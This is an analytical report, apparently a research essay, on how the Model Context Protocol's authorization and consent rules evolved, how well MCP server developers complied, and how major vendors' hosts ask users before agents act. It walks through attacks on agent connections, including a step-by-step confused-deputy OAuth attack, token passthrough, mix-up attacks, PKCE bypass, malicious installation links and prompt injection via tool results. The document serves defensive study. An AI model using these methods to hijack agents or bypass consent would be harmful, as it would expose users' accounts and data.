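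The maintainers merged the proposal that month, and the Model Context Protocol changelog for March 2025 lists "a comprehensive authorization framework" as its first major change. The March text allowed a separate authorization server, but by default it put the sign-in and token addresses on the MCP server's own domain. Twelve weeks later, the June revision classified MCP servers the way Hanson had recommended.

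The March framework, Model Context Protocol (2025), contained two features that matter for later changes. The first, a method called PKCE that the framework required all clients to use, protects the sign-in. When a user approves an application, the authorization server sends a short-lived code through the browser, and the application exchanges this code for a token. Another program could steal the code on the way. With PKCE, the application creates a secret before the sign-in starts and must present it along with the code, so a thief can't use the code alone.

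The other feature, Dynamic Client Registration, lets an application register itself with an OAuth service when it needs to connect. Usually a developer registers each application in advance and receives an ID for it, but an MCP host may connect to a server that the host's developers have never heard of. The maintainers recommended the feature because manual registration "would create friction for users".

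The authorization framework was optional. The specification said that implementations communicating over the web SHOULD follow it and local ones SHOULD NOT. But a server that followed it had to refuse any request without a valid token, which made the rule binding on every client that wanted to use that server, whereas none of the consent principles became binding in this way.

### Labels for dangerous tools

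The March revision also introduced tool annotations, labels that a server can use to indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside its own environment. Anthropic cited them to NIST as an example of security built into the protocol. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) traces their history for the project.

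Model Context Protocol (2026) sets cautious defaults. If the server leaves out the labels, the client should assume that a tool changes things, may destroy them and may reach the outside world. A host could use the labels to let an agent read freely but ask the user before the agent deletes anything.

The weakness of these annotations is that the server's author writes them. A malicious server can describe a tool that deletes files as one that only reads them, so clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, a programmer who writes as gyorgy complains that many developers mistook annotations for a permission system. Annotations can help a careful host ask for approval at the right moments if the server is honest, but they can't enforce honesty or care.

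By March 2026, contributors had filed five proposals for new annotations. The Model Context Protocol page on this work still lists as an open question how annotations should relate to the rules about keeping a human in the loop.

### The confused deputy

Several of the later changes address the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program with legitimate authority into using that authority on the attacker's behalf.

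Suppose a company runs an MCP server that connects AI applications to an online file store. Engineers call such a go-between a proxy. The file store knows the proxy under a single fixed ID, no matter which AI application is using it. The security guidance from Model Context Protocol describes an attack that would go like this:

1. Maria connects Claude to her files through the proxy. The file store asks for her permission, she agrees, and the file store leaves a cookie in her browser to record that she has approved the proxy.
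2. An attacker registers his own application with the proxy, which accepts new applications automatically. He gives a web address he controls as the place to send sign-in codes.
3. He sends Maria a link that starts a sign-in for his application, and she clicks on it.
4. The file store finds the cookie and skips its consent screen.
5. The proxy sends a code to the attacker's address. He exchanges it for a token and can now read Maria's files through the proxy.

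Maria agreed to let Claude read her files, but the file store recorded only that she had approved the proxy. The file store couldn't distinguish Claude from the second application. The proxy could, but it never requested her approval for the second application.

To fix this, the proxy must keep a list of the applications each user has approved and show its own consent page before it sends anyone to the file store. The page has to name the application, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the tokens. The June 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), made consent for each self-registered application a MUST. This consent rule is unusually easy to check, because a researcher can register a second application with a proxy and see whether a new consent page appears.

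The confused deputy problem can also arise without anyone tricking the user. In token passthrough, an MCP server accepts a token issued for another service and forwards it unchanged. The receiving service may assume that the MCP server has checked the token. Its logs may then identify the wrong sender, and a thief with a stolen token can use the MCP server to extract data. The June rules forbid token passthrough. A server must reject tokens that were not issued for it and obtain its own token for any service it calls.

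A server can reject such tokens only if it knows which server each one was meant for. Clients must therefore send a resource indicator, a field that names the server they intend to use the token with. According to the changelog, Model Context Protocol (2025), this requirement is meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. For example, if a user connects an agent to a weather server run by criminals, a token bound to that server won't give them access to the user's calendar.

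This protection works only if the authorization server reads the field and binds the token accordingly, and many authorization servers belong to companies that never took part in MCP. The 2026 specification still limits the benefits to cases where the authorization server "supports the capability" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients have to send the field regardless, so that the protection starts working as soon as authorization servers add support.

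### More consent rules in November 2025

The November 2025 revision contains most of the progress on user consent, some of which concerns installation. That July, Delimarsky (2025) pointed out in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* that the specification had no explicit security requirements for applications that install a local server with one click. An attacker could send someone a link with a crafted configuration, and the application would run any commands in it. The client now has to show the exact command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous, and get explicit approval before running anything.

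The rules also became stricter for elicitation, a feature introduced in the June revision that lets a server ask the user a question through the host. The June revision recommended that applications make clear which server was asking and let the user decline, using the word SHOULD (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The November revision changed both recommendations to MUSTs (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It also added a second method, in which the server sends the user to a web page, and required servers to use it for passwords and other credentials. Before opening the page, the client must display the site's address and get the user's consent.

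The maintainers also added a standard way for a server to report a missing permission, as in the calendar example. The identity company Auth0 explains that an agent therefore doesn't have to request every permission at the start. This helps only if the client and server begin with a narrow set of permissions, which the rules recommend but don't require.

Finally, client metadata documents offered an alternative to self-registration. An application's developer publishes a file about it at a web address, which serves as the application's ID. An authorization server fetches the file when it first encounters the application. The address gives the server at least a domain name by which to identify the application, whereas an application that registers itself can claim any name. But fetching the file creates a new risk, because a stranger supplies the address and could point it to a private system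 inside the company's network. Under the security guidance, authorization servers should block such addresses.

New rules also take time to reach products. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 revision as the more widely implemented one.

### Stricter sign-in rules in 2026

The maintainers hardened authorization again in the July 2026 revision. An MCP host may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and a malicious one can attempt a mix-up attack, in which it tries to make the host send it a code that an honest server issued. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes this attack as more prevalent in MCP than elsewhere because a single client connects to so many servers.

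As a defense, the authorization server identifies itself in its reply, in a field called `iss`, short for issuer. Before the client uses the code, it must compare this name with the one it recorded at the start. This defense is weakened because the specification only recommends (SHOULD) that authorization servers include the field. If it's missing, a client may accept the reply unless the server has advertised that it always sends the field. The maintainers expect to require the field in a future revision and have asked for authorization servers to start supplying it now.

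According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, when a client registers with an authorization server, it must also store the credentials it receives under that server's name and never use them with another authorization server. If an MCP server moves to a different authorization server, the client has to register again.

The maintainers also deprecated Dynamic Client Registration, 16 months after first recommending it, in favor of client metadata documents. The attack on Maria requires self-registration, along with the proxy's fixed ID, the cookie and the missing consent page. Dynamic Client Registration will keep working for now because some authorization servers support nothing newer. Under a policy adopted in the same revision, a deprecated feature stays in the specification for at least twelve months. This gives companies time to plan, but it also prevents the maintainers from quickly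 removing a feature that turns out to be unsafe.

The maintainers deprecated two other features that bear on consent. Roots let a server ask which folders it should work in, and the maintainers now suggest passing folders to a tool directly or setting them in the server's configuration. Sampling let a server use the host's AI model, and developers should now have their servers call a model provider directly. Model Context Protocol's pre-release draft of the 2026 overview drops the consent principles on sampling but keeps the others unchanged.

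Dropping Sampling simplifies the protocol, but it doesn't clearly benefit users. Under the old principles, users were supposed to control the prompt and how much of the result the server could see. When a server calls a model provider itself, the host isn't involved, so it can't show the user the prompt or the result.

### Asking the user during a call

The most useful change for consent in 2026, Multi Round-Trip Requests, came out of work on reliability. Before July, a server that needed an answer from the user had to keep a connection open while it waited, which companies that spread their servers across many machines found hard. Under the new method, the server replies that it needs more input.

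For example, if an agent calls a tool that deletes files, the server might reply with the question "Delete 3 files?" and a block of data recording its progress. The client then repeats the call with the answer and the data attached, so any of the company's machines can finish the job. The server must treat the returned data as possibly altered by an attacker, and verify it if it affects what the caller is allowed to do.

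The change immediately affected at least one company's plans. Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase, which runs databases for developers, said in Model Context Protocol's release announcement that Supabase had wanted to ask such questions but couldn't do it easily with its existing setup. It now plans to ask users before it creates a project that costs money or runs a query that would delete data. No rule required Supabase to do this, but the maintainers had made it easier to ask for consent, much as Let's Encrypt made it easier to adopt encryption.

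The new method also stops a server from prompting users except while it is handling a request from the client. Earlier revisions recommended this limit, and the 2026 revision requires it. The design largely enforces the rule, because a server can now prompt a user only by replying to a request.

As in the calendar example, though, the server can't determine who answered. In Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the client gathers the information "from the user or other sources". In the official software kit for the Ruby programming language, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, the host's developer registers a function to handle questions, and the kit calls that function and resends the request automatically. The function might open a dialog box or always return "yes".

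### The changes side by side

The table classifies rules by whether a connection still works when a developer ignores them. Developers can ignore several rules marked MUST and still have a working connection.

| Revision | Change | Problem addressed | Wording | Binding or advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | Consent before data access and tool calls | Agents that act without permission | Lower-case "must" | Advisory |
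| 2025-03-26 | OAuth framework | No shared way to control access | Optional | Binding on clients if the server demands a token |
| 2025-03-26 | Tool annotations | Hosts can't tell reading from deleting | Hints | Advisory |
| 2025-06-18 | Resource indicators | Malicious servers reuse tokens | MUST | Binding only where other parties check them |
| 2025-06-18 | Ban on token passthrough | Confused deputy | MUST NOT | Advisory |
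| 2025-06-18 | Proxy consent for each application | Confused deputy | MUST | Advisory |
| 2025-11-25 | Client metadata documents | Applications unknown to the authorization server | SHOULD | Advisory |
| 2025-11-25 | Consent before one-click installation | Links that run hidden commands | MUST | Advisory |
| 2025-11-25 | Clear source and a way to decline when servers ask questions | Misleading requests | MUST, formerly SHOULD | Advisory |
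| 2026-07-28 | Issuer validation | Mix-up attacks | MUST for clients, SHOULD for authorization servers | Advisory for clients |
| 2026-07-28 | Credential binding | Credentials sent to the wrong authorization server | MUST | Advisory |
| 2026-07-28 | Questions only during a client's request | Unexpected prompts | MUST | Largely binding by design |
| 2026-07-28 | Deprecation of Roots, Sampling and Dynamic Client Registration | Features the maintainers want to retire | New software "should not adopt" them | Advisory until removal |

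### Did authorization harden while consent stood still?

The specification still recommends, but does not require, human approval of individual tool calls. Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends that applications show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, and ask for confirmation. Model Context Protocol (2026) still states that a human SHOULD be able to deny tool calls and that the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". Over the same period, authorization went from promised future work to a long list of requirements marked MUST.

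Consent requirements did become stricter in other parts of the specification. The rules for proxies, one-click installation and servers' questions to users are all MUSTs now, and none of them existed at launch. They apply when a user connects something new or answers a question from a server. The maintainers left the consent rules unchanged for when an agent that already has access decides to use it.

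Authorization is also less strict than its many MUST requirements suggest. It is still optional in the current Model Context Protocol specification, and a server that accepts tokens issued for other services works normally until someone abuses it.

A server that holds private data can reject a bad token without trusting the client, and its operator has its own reasons to make sure it does. The operator also wants to know whether the user approved an action, but no one outside the host can verify this, because all the evidence comes from the host.

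OAuth consent screens are a partial exception, because the host doesn't control them. But a user who lets an agent write to a calendar hasn't approved any particular invitation the agent sends. And under the MCP rules, the authorization server interacts with the user only "if necessary", so an employer could consent on behalf of all its employees.

### Why the maintainers left approval to the host

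The maintainers' main reason, which Anthropic also gave at launch, is that a protocol can't enforce consent. It governs the messages between programs, which can't prove that someone read and understood a dialog box.

They also want developers to be free to choose their own interface. A chat application can show an approval button, but a program that checks stock levels overnight has no user there to click it. The March 2025 rules explicitly provided for clients that act on behalf of an application rather than a person, with a store's inventory as the example. Requiring a human to approve every call would have excluded this use or forced developers to fake the approval.

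The third consideration was simplicity, which the January 2025 proposal described as one of MCP's principles. To preserve it, the June rules adopt only a selected part of the OAuth standards. This fits Anderson's account of why platforms demand little of developers, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's motive was commercial, since simpler rules can also improve security if developers are more likely to follow them.

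### Should the rules have been binding from the start?

Much of the case against MCP's early design comes from the project's own documents. Anthropic wrote in November 2024 that MCP involved arbitrary code execution, but the rule about showing users a command before running it came a year later, even though it required only a dialog box. Hanson explained how to separate the two jobs before the maintainers merged the first framework, and they released that framework anyway. At launch, a strict rule could have broken few users' software. By the time the maintainers wrote the later rules, they had to keep old authorization servers working, so authorization servers still don't have to include the `iss` field.

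A critic could add that the protocol could always have done more to enforce consent than Anthropic suggested. From the start, every tool call could have included a field stating whether a person had approved it. A host could have filled in the field falsely, but a company whose software always reports "approved" is making a false statement, and customers, courts and journalists can hold it accountable. Google already requires a similar declaration when it makes developers state that their application serves an AI agent. Anthropic could also have built the software kits so that a client could not call a tool labeled destructive until the client's developer had added a way to ask the user.

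The best defense of keeping the March 2025 authorization framework optional is that the maintainers didn't yet know which rules were right. They revised its design within twelve weeks and later abandoned the registration method it recommended. If they had required every server to use the framework, more developers would have had to build it and then rebuild it. Authorization would also have been pointless for most of the local servers that people used at first, and a more demanding protocol might have discouraged rivals from adopting it.

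This reply works for authorization but not for the installation warning, which required little work and was easy to get right. It also doesn't explain why the software kits lacked cautious defaults, which developers could have changed if they had good reason.

Approval of tool calls is a harder case because the recommendation is too vague to be binding. The maintainers never specified which operations need an approval prompt or what the prompt should contain. The installation rule, by contrast, requires that the user see the full, exact command, which a tester can check in a minute. To write an equally precise rule for tool calls, the maintainers would first have to decide which actions are dangerous, and they can't rely on annotations for this as long as servers can mislabel their own tools.

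Since July 2026, the maintainers have had a better way to test what they specify. A proposal to change the standard can't become final until the project's conformance suite, a set of automated tests, includes a matching scenario. The maintainers also use the suite to score the official software kits. These tests can show that a kit checks the issuer's name, but not that a finished product asks its users anything.

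But server owners don't have to wait for a better rule. The protocol's method for sending a user to a web page lets a server ask for consent on its own site, where the host doesn't relay the answer. A bank could require this before every transfer and refuse any the user hadn't approved there, so its tools would require consent in every host. This would slow the agent down, and an agent that controls the user's browser might be able to click the button itself unless the bank also asked for a password or a fingerprint.

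## Did the developers of MCP servers follow the security guidance?

Many developers did not follow the guidance, though compliance varies a lot by rule. The specification largely lets a server's developer decide who can connect, what the server can access on the machine where it runs, and whether it needs approval before deleting something. Since 2025, researchers have examined thousands of servers, mostly by scanning published source code and sometimes by contacting servers over the internet, and the two methods have produced quite different results.

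### How many listed servers are real projects?

*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected listings from six online markets for MCP software in the summer of 2025. It found 16,950 distinct servers, then filtered out empty placeholders, copies of other projects with nothing added, unfilled templates and abandoned code. This left 8,060 servers and 341 clients, so more than half of the listed servers were of little or no use. A hand check of 500 entries showed that the filter was correct for about 93.5% of them.

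The filter was supposed to exclude projects that had been inactive for more than a year, but 21.9% of the servers it kept had been inactive that long. A percentage of "all MCP servers" therefore includes many experiments that hardly anyone uses, and a security flaw in one of those may never hurt anybody.

Guo and colleagues also looked at how quickly developers adopted the March 2025 revision, which introduced a new transport, the method a client and a remote server use to exchange messages. By August, 95 of the 341 clients supported the new transport. They call this slow, but five months is not long for small projects, and the figure covers only clients.

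A later census, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), scanned the source code of 14,353 of the 21,643 entries in the official MCP registry, a public directory where anyone can list a server. Only 308 of the scanned servers still declared the old transport in August 2026, though the registry probably underrepresents older software because its records go back only to September 2025. Developers who don't update their transport seem to neglect other things too, since 44% of those 308 servers had at least one serious security finding, compared with 12% of those on the new transport.

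### What can a server reach?

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the access its task requires. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the code of 2,562 applications from a single market for functions that touch sensitive resources. They found network functions in 1,438 (56%), system functions, such as those that start other programs, in 1,237 (48%), file functions in 613 (24%) and direct memory access in 25 (1%). A server on a user's own computer typically gets this access automatically, whereas a phone app has to request permission for much of it.

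These numbers indicate how much damage a malicious or hijacked server could do. They don't show how many developers ignored least privilege, because a weather server has to use the network and a document editor has to open files. Li and colleagues also concluded that obscure projects are riskier, because projects with ten GitHub stars or fewer accounted for 1,837 of the sensitive calls. But most MCP servers are obscure (the median server in Kraishan's census has one star), so we would expect them to make most of the calls even if they were no riskier. Kraishan found almost no correlation between stars and security findings.

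Kraishan's scanner checked for excessive access more directly and flagged 0.88% of servers. Only 10 of the 42 flags that Kraishan checked by hand were correct, which lowers the estimate to 0.21%. But a scanner like this can detect a permission that covers everything, not a narrower one that is still too broad, so the true share could be much higher.

### Who can connect?

Authentication is easier to measure, because a researcher can contact a server and see whether it requires credentials. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the public internet. Of these, 41% let anyone use their tools, 29% accepted a fixed key, and 30% used OAuth. *Exposed by Design* (2026), by the independent researcher Padilla, found a smaller share of open servers, and Kraishan found a much smaller one.

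| Study | Servers examined | Open without authentication | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 41% | Many may be tests or demonstrations |
| Padilla | 464 live servers | 23% | Leaves out servers that answered with an authentication error |
| Kraishan | Source code of 14,353 servers | 7% (10% before correction for false alarms) | Includes local servers, which often need no sign-in |

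Kraishan's figure is low partly because so many registry servers run on the user's own machine. The gap between the other two is harder to explain, since Padilla's method should have produced a higher share of open servers than a full count, but it produced a lower one. Padilla's finding that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth is less alarming than it looks, because it counts servers that use fixed keys and the sample excludes servers that demanded credentials at once. Many of these servers are also short-lived. Of the 464 that Padilla found on July 21, 2026, 193 had disappeared three days later.

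An open server doesn't necessarily break a rule either, since authorization is optional. A server that offers public documentation may not need it. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data.

The servers that did adopt OAuth are a better test, because their developers had chosen to use the framework but could still get it wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them from start to finish and found at least one flaw in each. In 114, anyone could register an application and have sign-in codes sent to any address. In 81, an attacker could get around PKCE, which protects against stolen codes. The 119 are not a random sample, because they all supported self-registration and the sample excludes 316 servers with strict corporate access controls, which may have been among the best protected.

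Under MCP's security guidance, a server that acts as a proxy for another service MUST show users the address that will receive the sign-in code. Of the 119 servers, 81 were proxies of this kind and 72 did not show the address on their consent page. At least 34 servers must be in both groups, so at least that many appear to have broken the rule.

Developers struggled with OAuth long before MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attackers could get around PKCE at 43% of the providers in that study that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. The samples differ too much to blame MCP for the higher rate, but the protocol clearly didn't solve the existing problem.

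Kraishan's census also covers an outright ban, the June 2025 rule against forwarding a token issued for another service. The scanner found violations in 98 servers, or 0.54% after correction, but the true rate could be far higher. Kraishan also read 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two of them forwarded tokens. If those 120 files were typical of the almost 249,000 in the census, the scanner missed roughly 4,000 files with this flaw.

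### Do servers ask before they delete anything?

Tools that change things rose from 27% to 65% of agents' tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026, according to an analysis of 177,436 tools cited in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026).

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) estimates how often MCP servers require confirmation before destructive actions, such as deleting data, sending messages or moving money. The researchers drew 366 tools from 1,000 projects in the official registry and had AI models classify each one from its code, which left 269 destructive tools. Two people checked 60 of the classifications and agreed with 58 on the type of confirmation. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval: 82 to 95%) and that another 9% have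 a confirmation step that the AI model using the tool can complete by itself. Such a step gives no protection if the model is following an attacker's instructions.

MCP lets a server ask the user a question through the host, but only 36 of the 1,000 projects mentioned this feature. In 19 of them, at least one tool used it by default before a destructive action. Those 19 projects had 168 such tools. If the host couldn't pass on the question, 130 of the tools could still run without a person's answer, and the other 38 would not run.

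The specification doesn't cover what a server should do in that situation, so developers have guessed what hosts do. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", which is true of only some hosts. Most of these developers have not broken a rule, since the specification leaves approval mainly to the host.

### Three failures

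Zhou and colleagues reported the flaws they confirmed to the affected companies, and nine of those flaws received entries in CVE, the public catalog of software flaws. They withheld the companies' names and did not take over real accounts. They recommended fixes but did not record which ones the companies made. The three cases below differ in how far the specification was to blame.

One company's MCP server for customer records was meant for internal use, but the company mistakenly left out authentication, so anyone who could connect to it could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and street addresses. The MCP specification has recommended authorization for web servers since March 2025 but doesn't require it, so the developer either ignored that advice or built the server before the advice existed.

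A second server, which gave AI coding tools access to software error reports, let anyone register an application and choose where the sign-in codes were sent. An attacker who persuaded a user to approve his application could take over that user's session. Zhou and colleagues recommend that servers restrict where codes can be sent or replace self-registration with client metadata documents. The developer had created the vulnerability by following the specification's early recommendation to support self-registration. Seven of the nine cataloged flaws were of this kind.

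The third server let agents read and edit documents in an online workspace. It let an attacker change the address where the sign-in code was sent and did not require PKCE, so the attacker could obtain a code and use it to take over the account. To fix this, the server must reject unregistered addresses and any sign-in without PKCE. The specification already required authorization servers to check the address, but the developer did not follow it. The PKCE rule did not help because it applied to clients, and an attacker can ignore it unless the server enforces it.

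### Can software kits and registries turn advice into defaults?

Developers can follow the specification without reading it if their software does so automatically. Some evidence suggests this happens with input checking, which the specification requires of servers. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official Python and TypeScript kits check messages with two libraries, Pydantic and Zod. Guo and colleagues found that servers in those languages often use the same libraries, while developers of Go and Rust servers were generally left to write their own checks. This pattern is consistent with developers using what the kit gives them, but both libraries were popular before MCP, and a project can list a library without using it well.

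Omissions in the kits spread to servers in the same way. Sun and colleagues confirmed 13 places where the Python kit failed to enforce the specification and 19 in the TypeScript kit, though both kits had passed all 42 applicable tests in the project's own conformance suite. Sun and colleagues then tested live servers for two of these gaps, which involve malformed web addresses in descriptive fields. All 32 servers that completed the connection accepted the bad addresses. The flaw is minor, but this is good evidence that developers rarely add checks that the kit lacks.

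The official kits for different programming languages also differ in which parts of the specification they implement. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) counted 275 clauses in the June 2025 revision, of which only 59 are unconditional MUSTs. Its analysis flagged 1,270 omissions across ten official kits, about 14% of them false alarms. For example, the specification recommends that a server notify clients when its list of tools changes, which the TypeScript kit did but the Python kit did not.

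Kraishan also blames defaults for most of the open servers, and recommends that server frameworks accept only local connections and require authentication unless the developer decides otherwise. The explanation is plausible and the change would take little effort, though Kraishan didn't measure how many developers had copied the unsafe settings from a template.

A registry could refuse to list servers that fail basic checks, or warn users when a server changes. The official registry is poorly suited to giving those warnings because it doesn't record the definitions of a server's tools. If a tool that only read files last week could delete them this week, the registry would show no difference. Among 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but users can't tell a routine move from a takeover,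 and Kraishan wants clients to ask for consent again when a server moves. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes an optional addition to MCP that would let a host check a server's credentials before admitting it. Even with both changes, developers could bypass the registry by publishing through other markets or distributing the code themselves.

The owner of a reviewed directory has more power, because it decides which servers appear in a product. Anthropic has this power through its directory for Claude. Companies can do something similar with a gateway, a program between their employees' agents and outside servers that can block unapproved servers, require a sign-in and log each call. Either could make an advisory rule binding on developers who want to reach those users. A record of rejected servers, or a lower rate of flaws among approved servers than among others, would be good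 evidence that they do. Neither Kraishan's sample nor that of Zhou and colleagues separates approved servers from the rest.

### The missing comparison

The data on sign-in and confirmation matter most for whether a lab can spread safety conventions through infrastructure. The counts of abandoned projects and sensitive functions have little bearing on it. Zhou and colleagues counted a server as live only if it completed MCP's opening exchange, so every server they counted followed that required part of the protocol. Only 30% used OAuth for sign-in, and fewer than 4% of projects in the registry sample mentioned the feature for asking the user to confirm an action. Developers adopted what they needed to connect and often skipped the rest, as the economics of standards would predict. At least for small developers, this is evidence against the premise that those who adopt a lab's infrastructure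 also adopt its safety conventions.

A census of MCP servers can't show whether people would be safer without a common protocol. Developers would still have connected agents to calendars and databases, using custom code that a census couldn't easily find and that might have been worse. But MCP made connections easy to build, so without it there might have been far fewer of them, and fewer customer databases that could leak through an agent.

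To settle this, researchers would need to find services that companies have connected to agents both through MCP and through custom code, and run the same tests on both connections. They would also need to estimate how many of the MCP connections would have existed anyway. The earlier study of 100 OAuth providers is the nearest substitute, but those were ordinary web services rather than connectors for agents.

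An easier test would compare servers built just before and just after an official kit began to enforce a rule. If the flaw became rare in new servers that used the kit but stayed common in those that didn't, the kit would probably be the cause. That would support the idea that whoever maintains the infrastructure can make it safer after release.

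## Did OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopt the consent conventions with the protocol?

OpenAI and Microsoft adopted MCP in 2025, and most of their products that use it now ask for permission before an agent changes anything, unless somebody alters the settings. But they would probably have asked without MCP, since both companies apply similar rules to tools that don't use it, and Microsoft's confirmation prompts for Copilot seem to come from an OpenAI design. They clearly did adopt MCP's label for marking a tool as read-only. Google adopted the protocol too, but there is much less evidence of what its agents ask their users.

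### When each company adopted MCP

On May 19, 2025, Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) announced that Windows 11 would support MCP, starting with a private preview for developers. Microsoft (2025) opened the preview to the public at its Ignite conference on November 18, and on December 5 Microsoft (2025) began sending it to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows. In March 2026, users still had to turn on a setting for experimental features, according to Origin's *ODR* (2026), a reverse-engineering study of the Windows software. Microsoft moved faster with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, telling administrators that agents built on MCP would be available by default in every customer organization.

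By early June 2025, developers could call MCP servers through OpenAI's Responses API, which lets them build the company's models into their own software. Some were already asking for help on OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI Responses API to MCP Server Connection Problems*. ChatGPT gained full MCP support in a beta version, which InfoQ covered that October in *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode* (2025). Before the beta, ChatGPT's built-in tools mostly fetched information, so users had few changes to approve.

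Google had adopted MCP by December 2025, when Anthropic listed Gemini among the products using it. In July 2026 Anna Berenberg, an engineering fellow at Google Cloud, welcomed the new revision in MCP's release announcement and said Google would use it across its developer tools. The consent checks on Google's servers, such as its calendar server, protect Google's data. They don't show whether Gemini asks users before calling another company's tool, so the evidence on host applications comes from OpenAI and Microsoft.

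### What the hosts ask before an agent acts

Anthropic's own products are the baseline for comparison. A Claude user can set an action to "always allow" or "needs approval", as in the calendar example, or block it outright. For longer tasks, Anthropic added a Plan Mode to Claude Code, in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before anything happens. Developers who build agents with Anthropic's software kit can write rules that allow or deny particular tools. In *Configure permissions*, Anthropic instructs them to supply a function that handles any case the rules don't cover.

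ChatGPT's developer mode has a similar default. As of September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT asks the user before any write action, and the user can inspect the exact data it would send. It can remember the answer, but only for one tool and one conversation, and it asks again if the user refreshes the page. ChatGPT is stricter here than Claude, where a user can approve an action permanently.

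By default, the Responses API requests approval before it shares any data with an MCP server, even when the call only reads something, according to OpenAI's *MCP servers*. OpenAI warns that it hasn't verified these servers and that a malicious one could steal anything in the model's conversation.

Visual Studio Code uses a permission level called Manual permissions by default. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* explains that the agent must ask for approval at this level before any action that the settings don't already approve. The user can approve a single call or trust every tool from a given MCP server. The program can also ask for approval after a tool has run, before the result enters the conversation. This second check helps defend against prompt injection because the user can stop hidden instructions from reaching the model.

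Microsoft 365 Copilot prompts the user for permission the first time it uses a plugin, an add-on that connects it to another service. After that, it does so before any operation that does more than retrieve data.

In the Windows preview, Microsoft runs contained servers under a separate user account, where they can use the internet but can't open the user's files without permission.

The table gives the month in which each set of settings was current.

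| Product, source and date | Approval by default | Reading and writing | Who can switch approval off | Tool annotations | Administrators and server review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude apps: Anthropic, April 2026 | Asks before acting in, for example, a Google account | User can set them separately | User, for each action or with Auto mode | Can signal that a pause is wise | Organization can require approval; Anthropic runs a directory |
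| ChatGPT developer mode: OpenAI, September 2026 | Asks before writes | Only writes need approval | User, for one tool in one conversation | Unlabeled tools count as writes | User can add a remote server |
| Responses API: OpenAI, September 2026 | Asks before every call | No difference | Developer, for some tools or all | No role described | OpenAI doesn't verify servers |
| Visual Studio Code: Microsoft, November 2026 | Asks unless a setting approves the action | Common read-only commands run without asking | User, unless the organization forbids it | No role described | Organization can block permission levels and force approval of chosen tools |
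| Microsoft 365 Copilot: Microsoft, May 2026 | Asks on first use, then before writes | Reads need no approval after first use | Plugin's developer, by labeling a tool read-only | Read-only label removes later prompts | Administrators can approve or reject servers, in preview |
| Windows preview: Microsoft, June 2026 | Asks before servers reach user files | No difference described | User can reduce protections | No role described | Administrators can control access for each agent |

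### Who answers the prompt

The Responses API has the strictest default in the table, but it sends approval requests to the developer's program rather than to the user. The program might show the user a dialog box before answering, or it might approve every request. OpenAI's kit for building agents includes a standard way for code to approve or reject MCP calls, so the agent can continue without waiting for a person.

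OpenAI's examples also make it easy to skip the approval step. Its guide to MCP servers contains eight sample configurations. Five switch approval off for the whole server, and a sixth switches it off for two named tools. Three of the five only connect the model to dice-rolling tools, but the other two connect it to a Dropbox account and a Google calendar. The guide does advise developers to require approval for any sensitive action. Nobody has counted how many developers copy the samples.

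Another OpenAI service, the Agents API, calls MCP tools on the developer's behalf. According to OpenAI's *MCP connections* in September 2026, developers' applications didn't need to handle each call, and developers could limit an agent to a list of allowed tools. The document described no approval step, though OpenAI may offer one elsewhere. A list of allowed tools is a form of advance consent by the developer.

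Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build agents, supported MCP before it had a basic consent control. By May 2026, its agents could use MCP servers that an administrator had approved, according to Microsoft's instructions to administrators. A switch that would make an agent wait for a person before using a particular tool, such as one that sends emails or processes payments, was still listed as "in development" on September 1 (Microsoft, 2026). The pause wouldn't depend on the agent following its instructions, but it wouldn't be on by default, because each agent's maker would decide whether to use it.

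### Models that approve other models' actions

Visual Studio Code has two permission levels above Manual. With Assisted permissions, a language model checks each tool call, and the user decides only on those it doesn't approve. "Allow all" runs every call without asking the user. When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs inside Visual Studio Code, the user can similarly answer its requests, send them to an automatic reviewer, or give it full access. Anthropic's Auto mode also relies on an automated check.

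All three companies therefore let users choose between approving actions themselves and leaving most approvals to software. This idea didn't come from MCP, which recommends that a human be able to deny tool calls. The companies may have copied one another, or they may have responded separately to users who were tired of prompts. Either way, their permission systems can become similar without MCP's influence, which weakens any argument that similar prompts must have come from MCP.

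Visual Studio Code's Autopilot mode approves all tools and automatically answers questions that would otherwise hold up the agent. If these include questions from an MCP server, the server could receive a "yes" that no person gave. The editor also always uses "Allow all" for agents that work on a separate copy of the user's code. The copy limits damage to the code but doesn't protect outside services that the agent can change.

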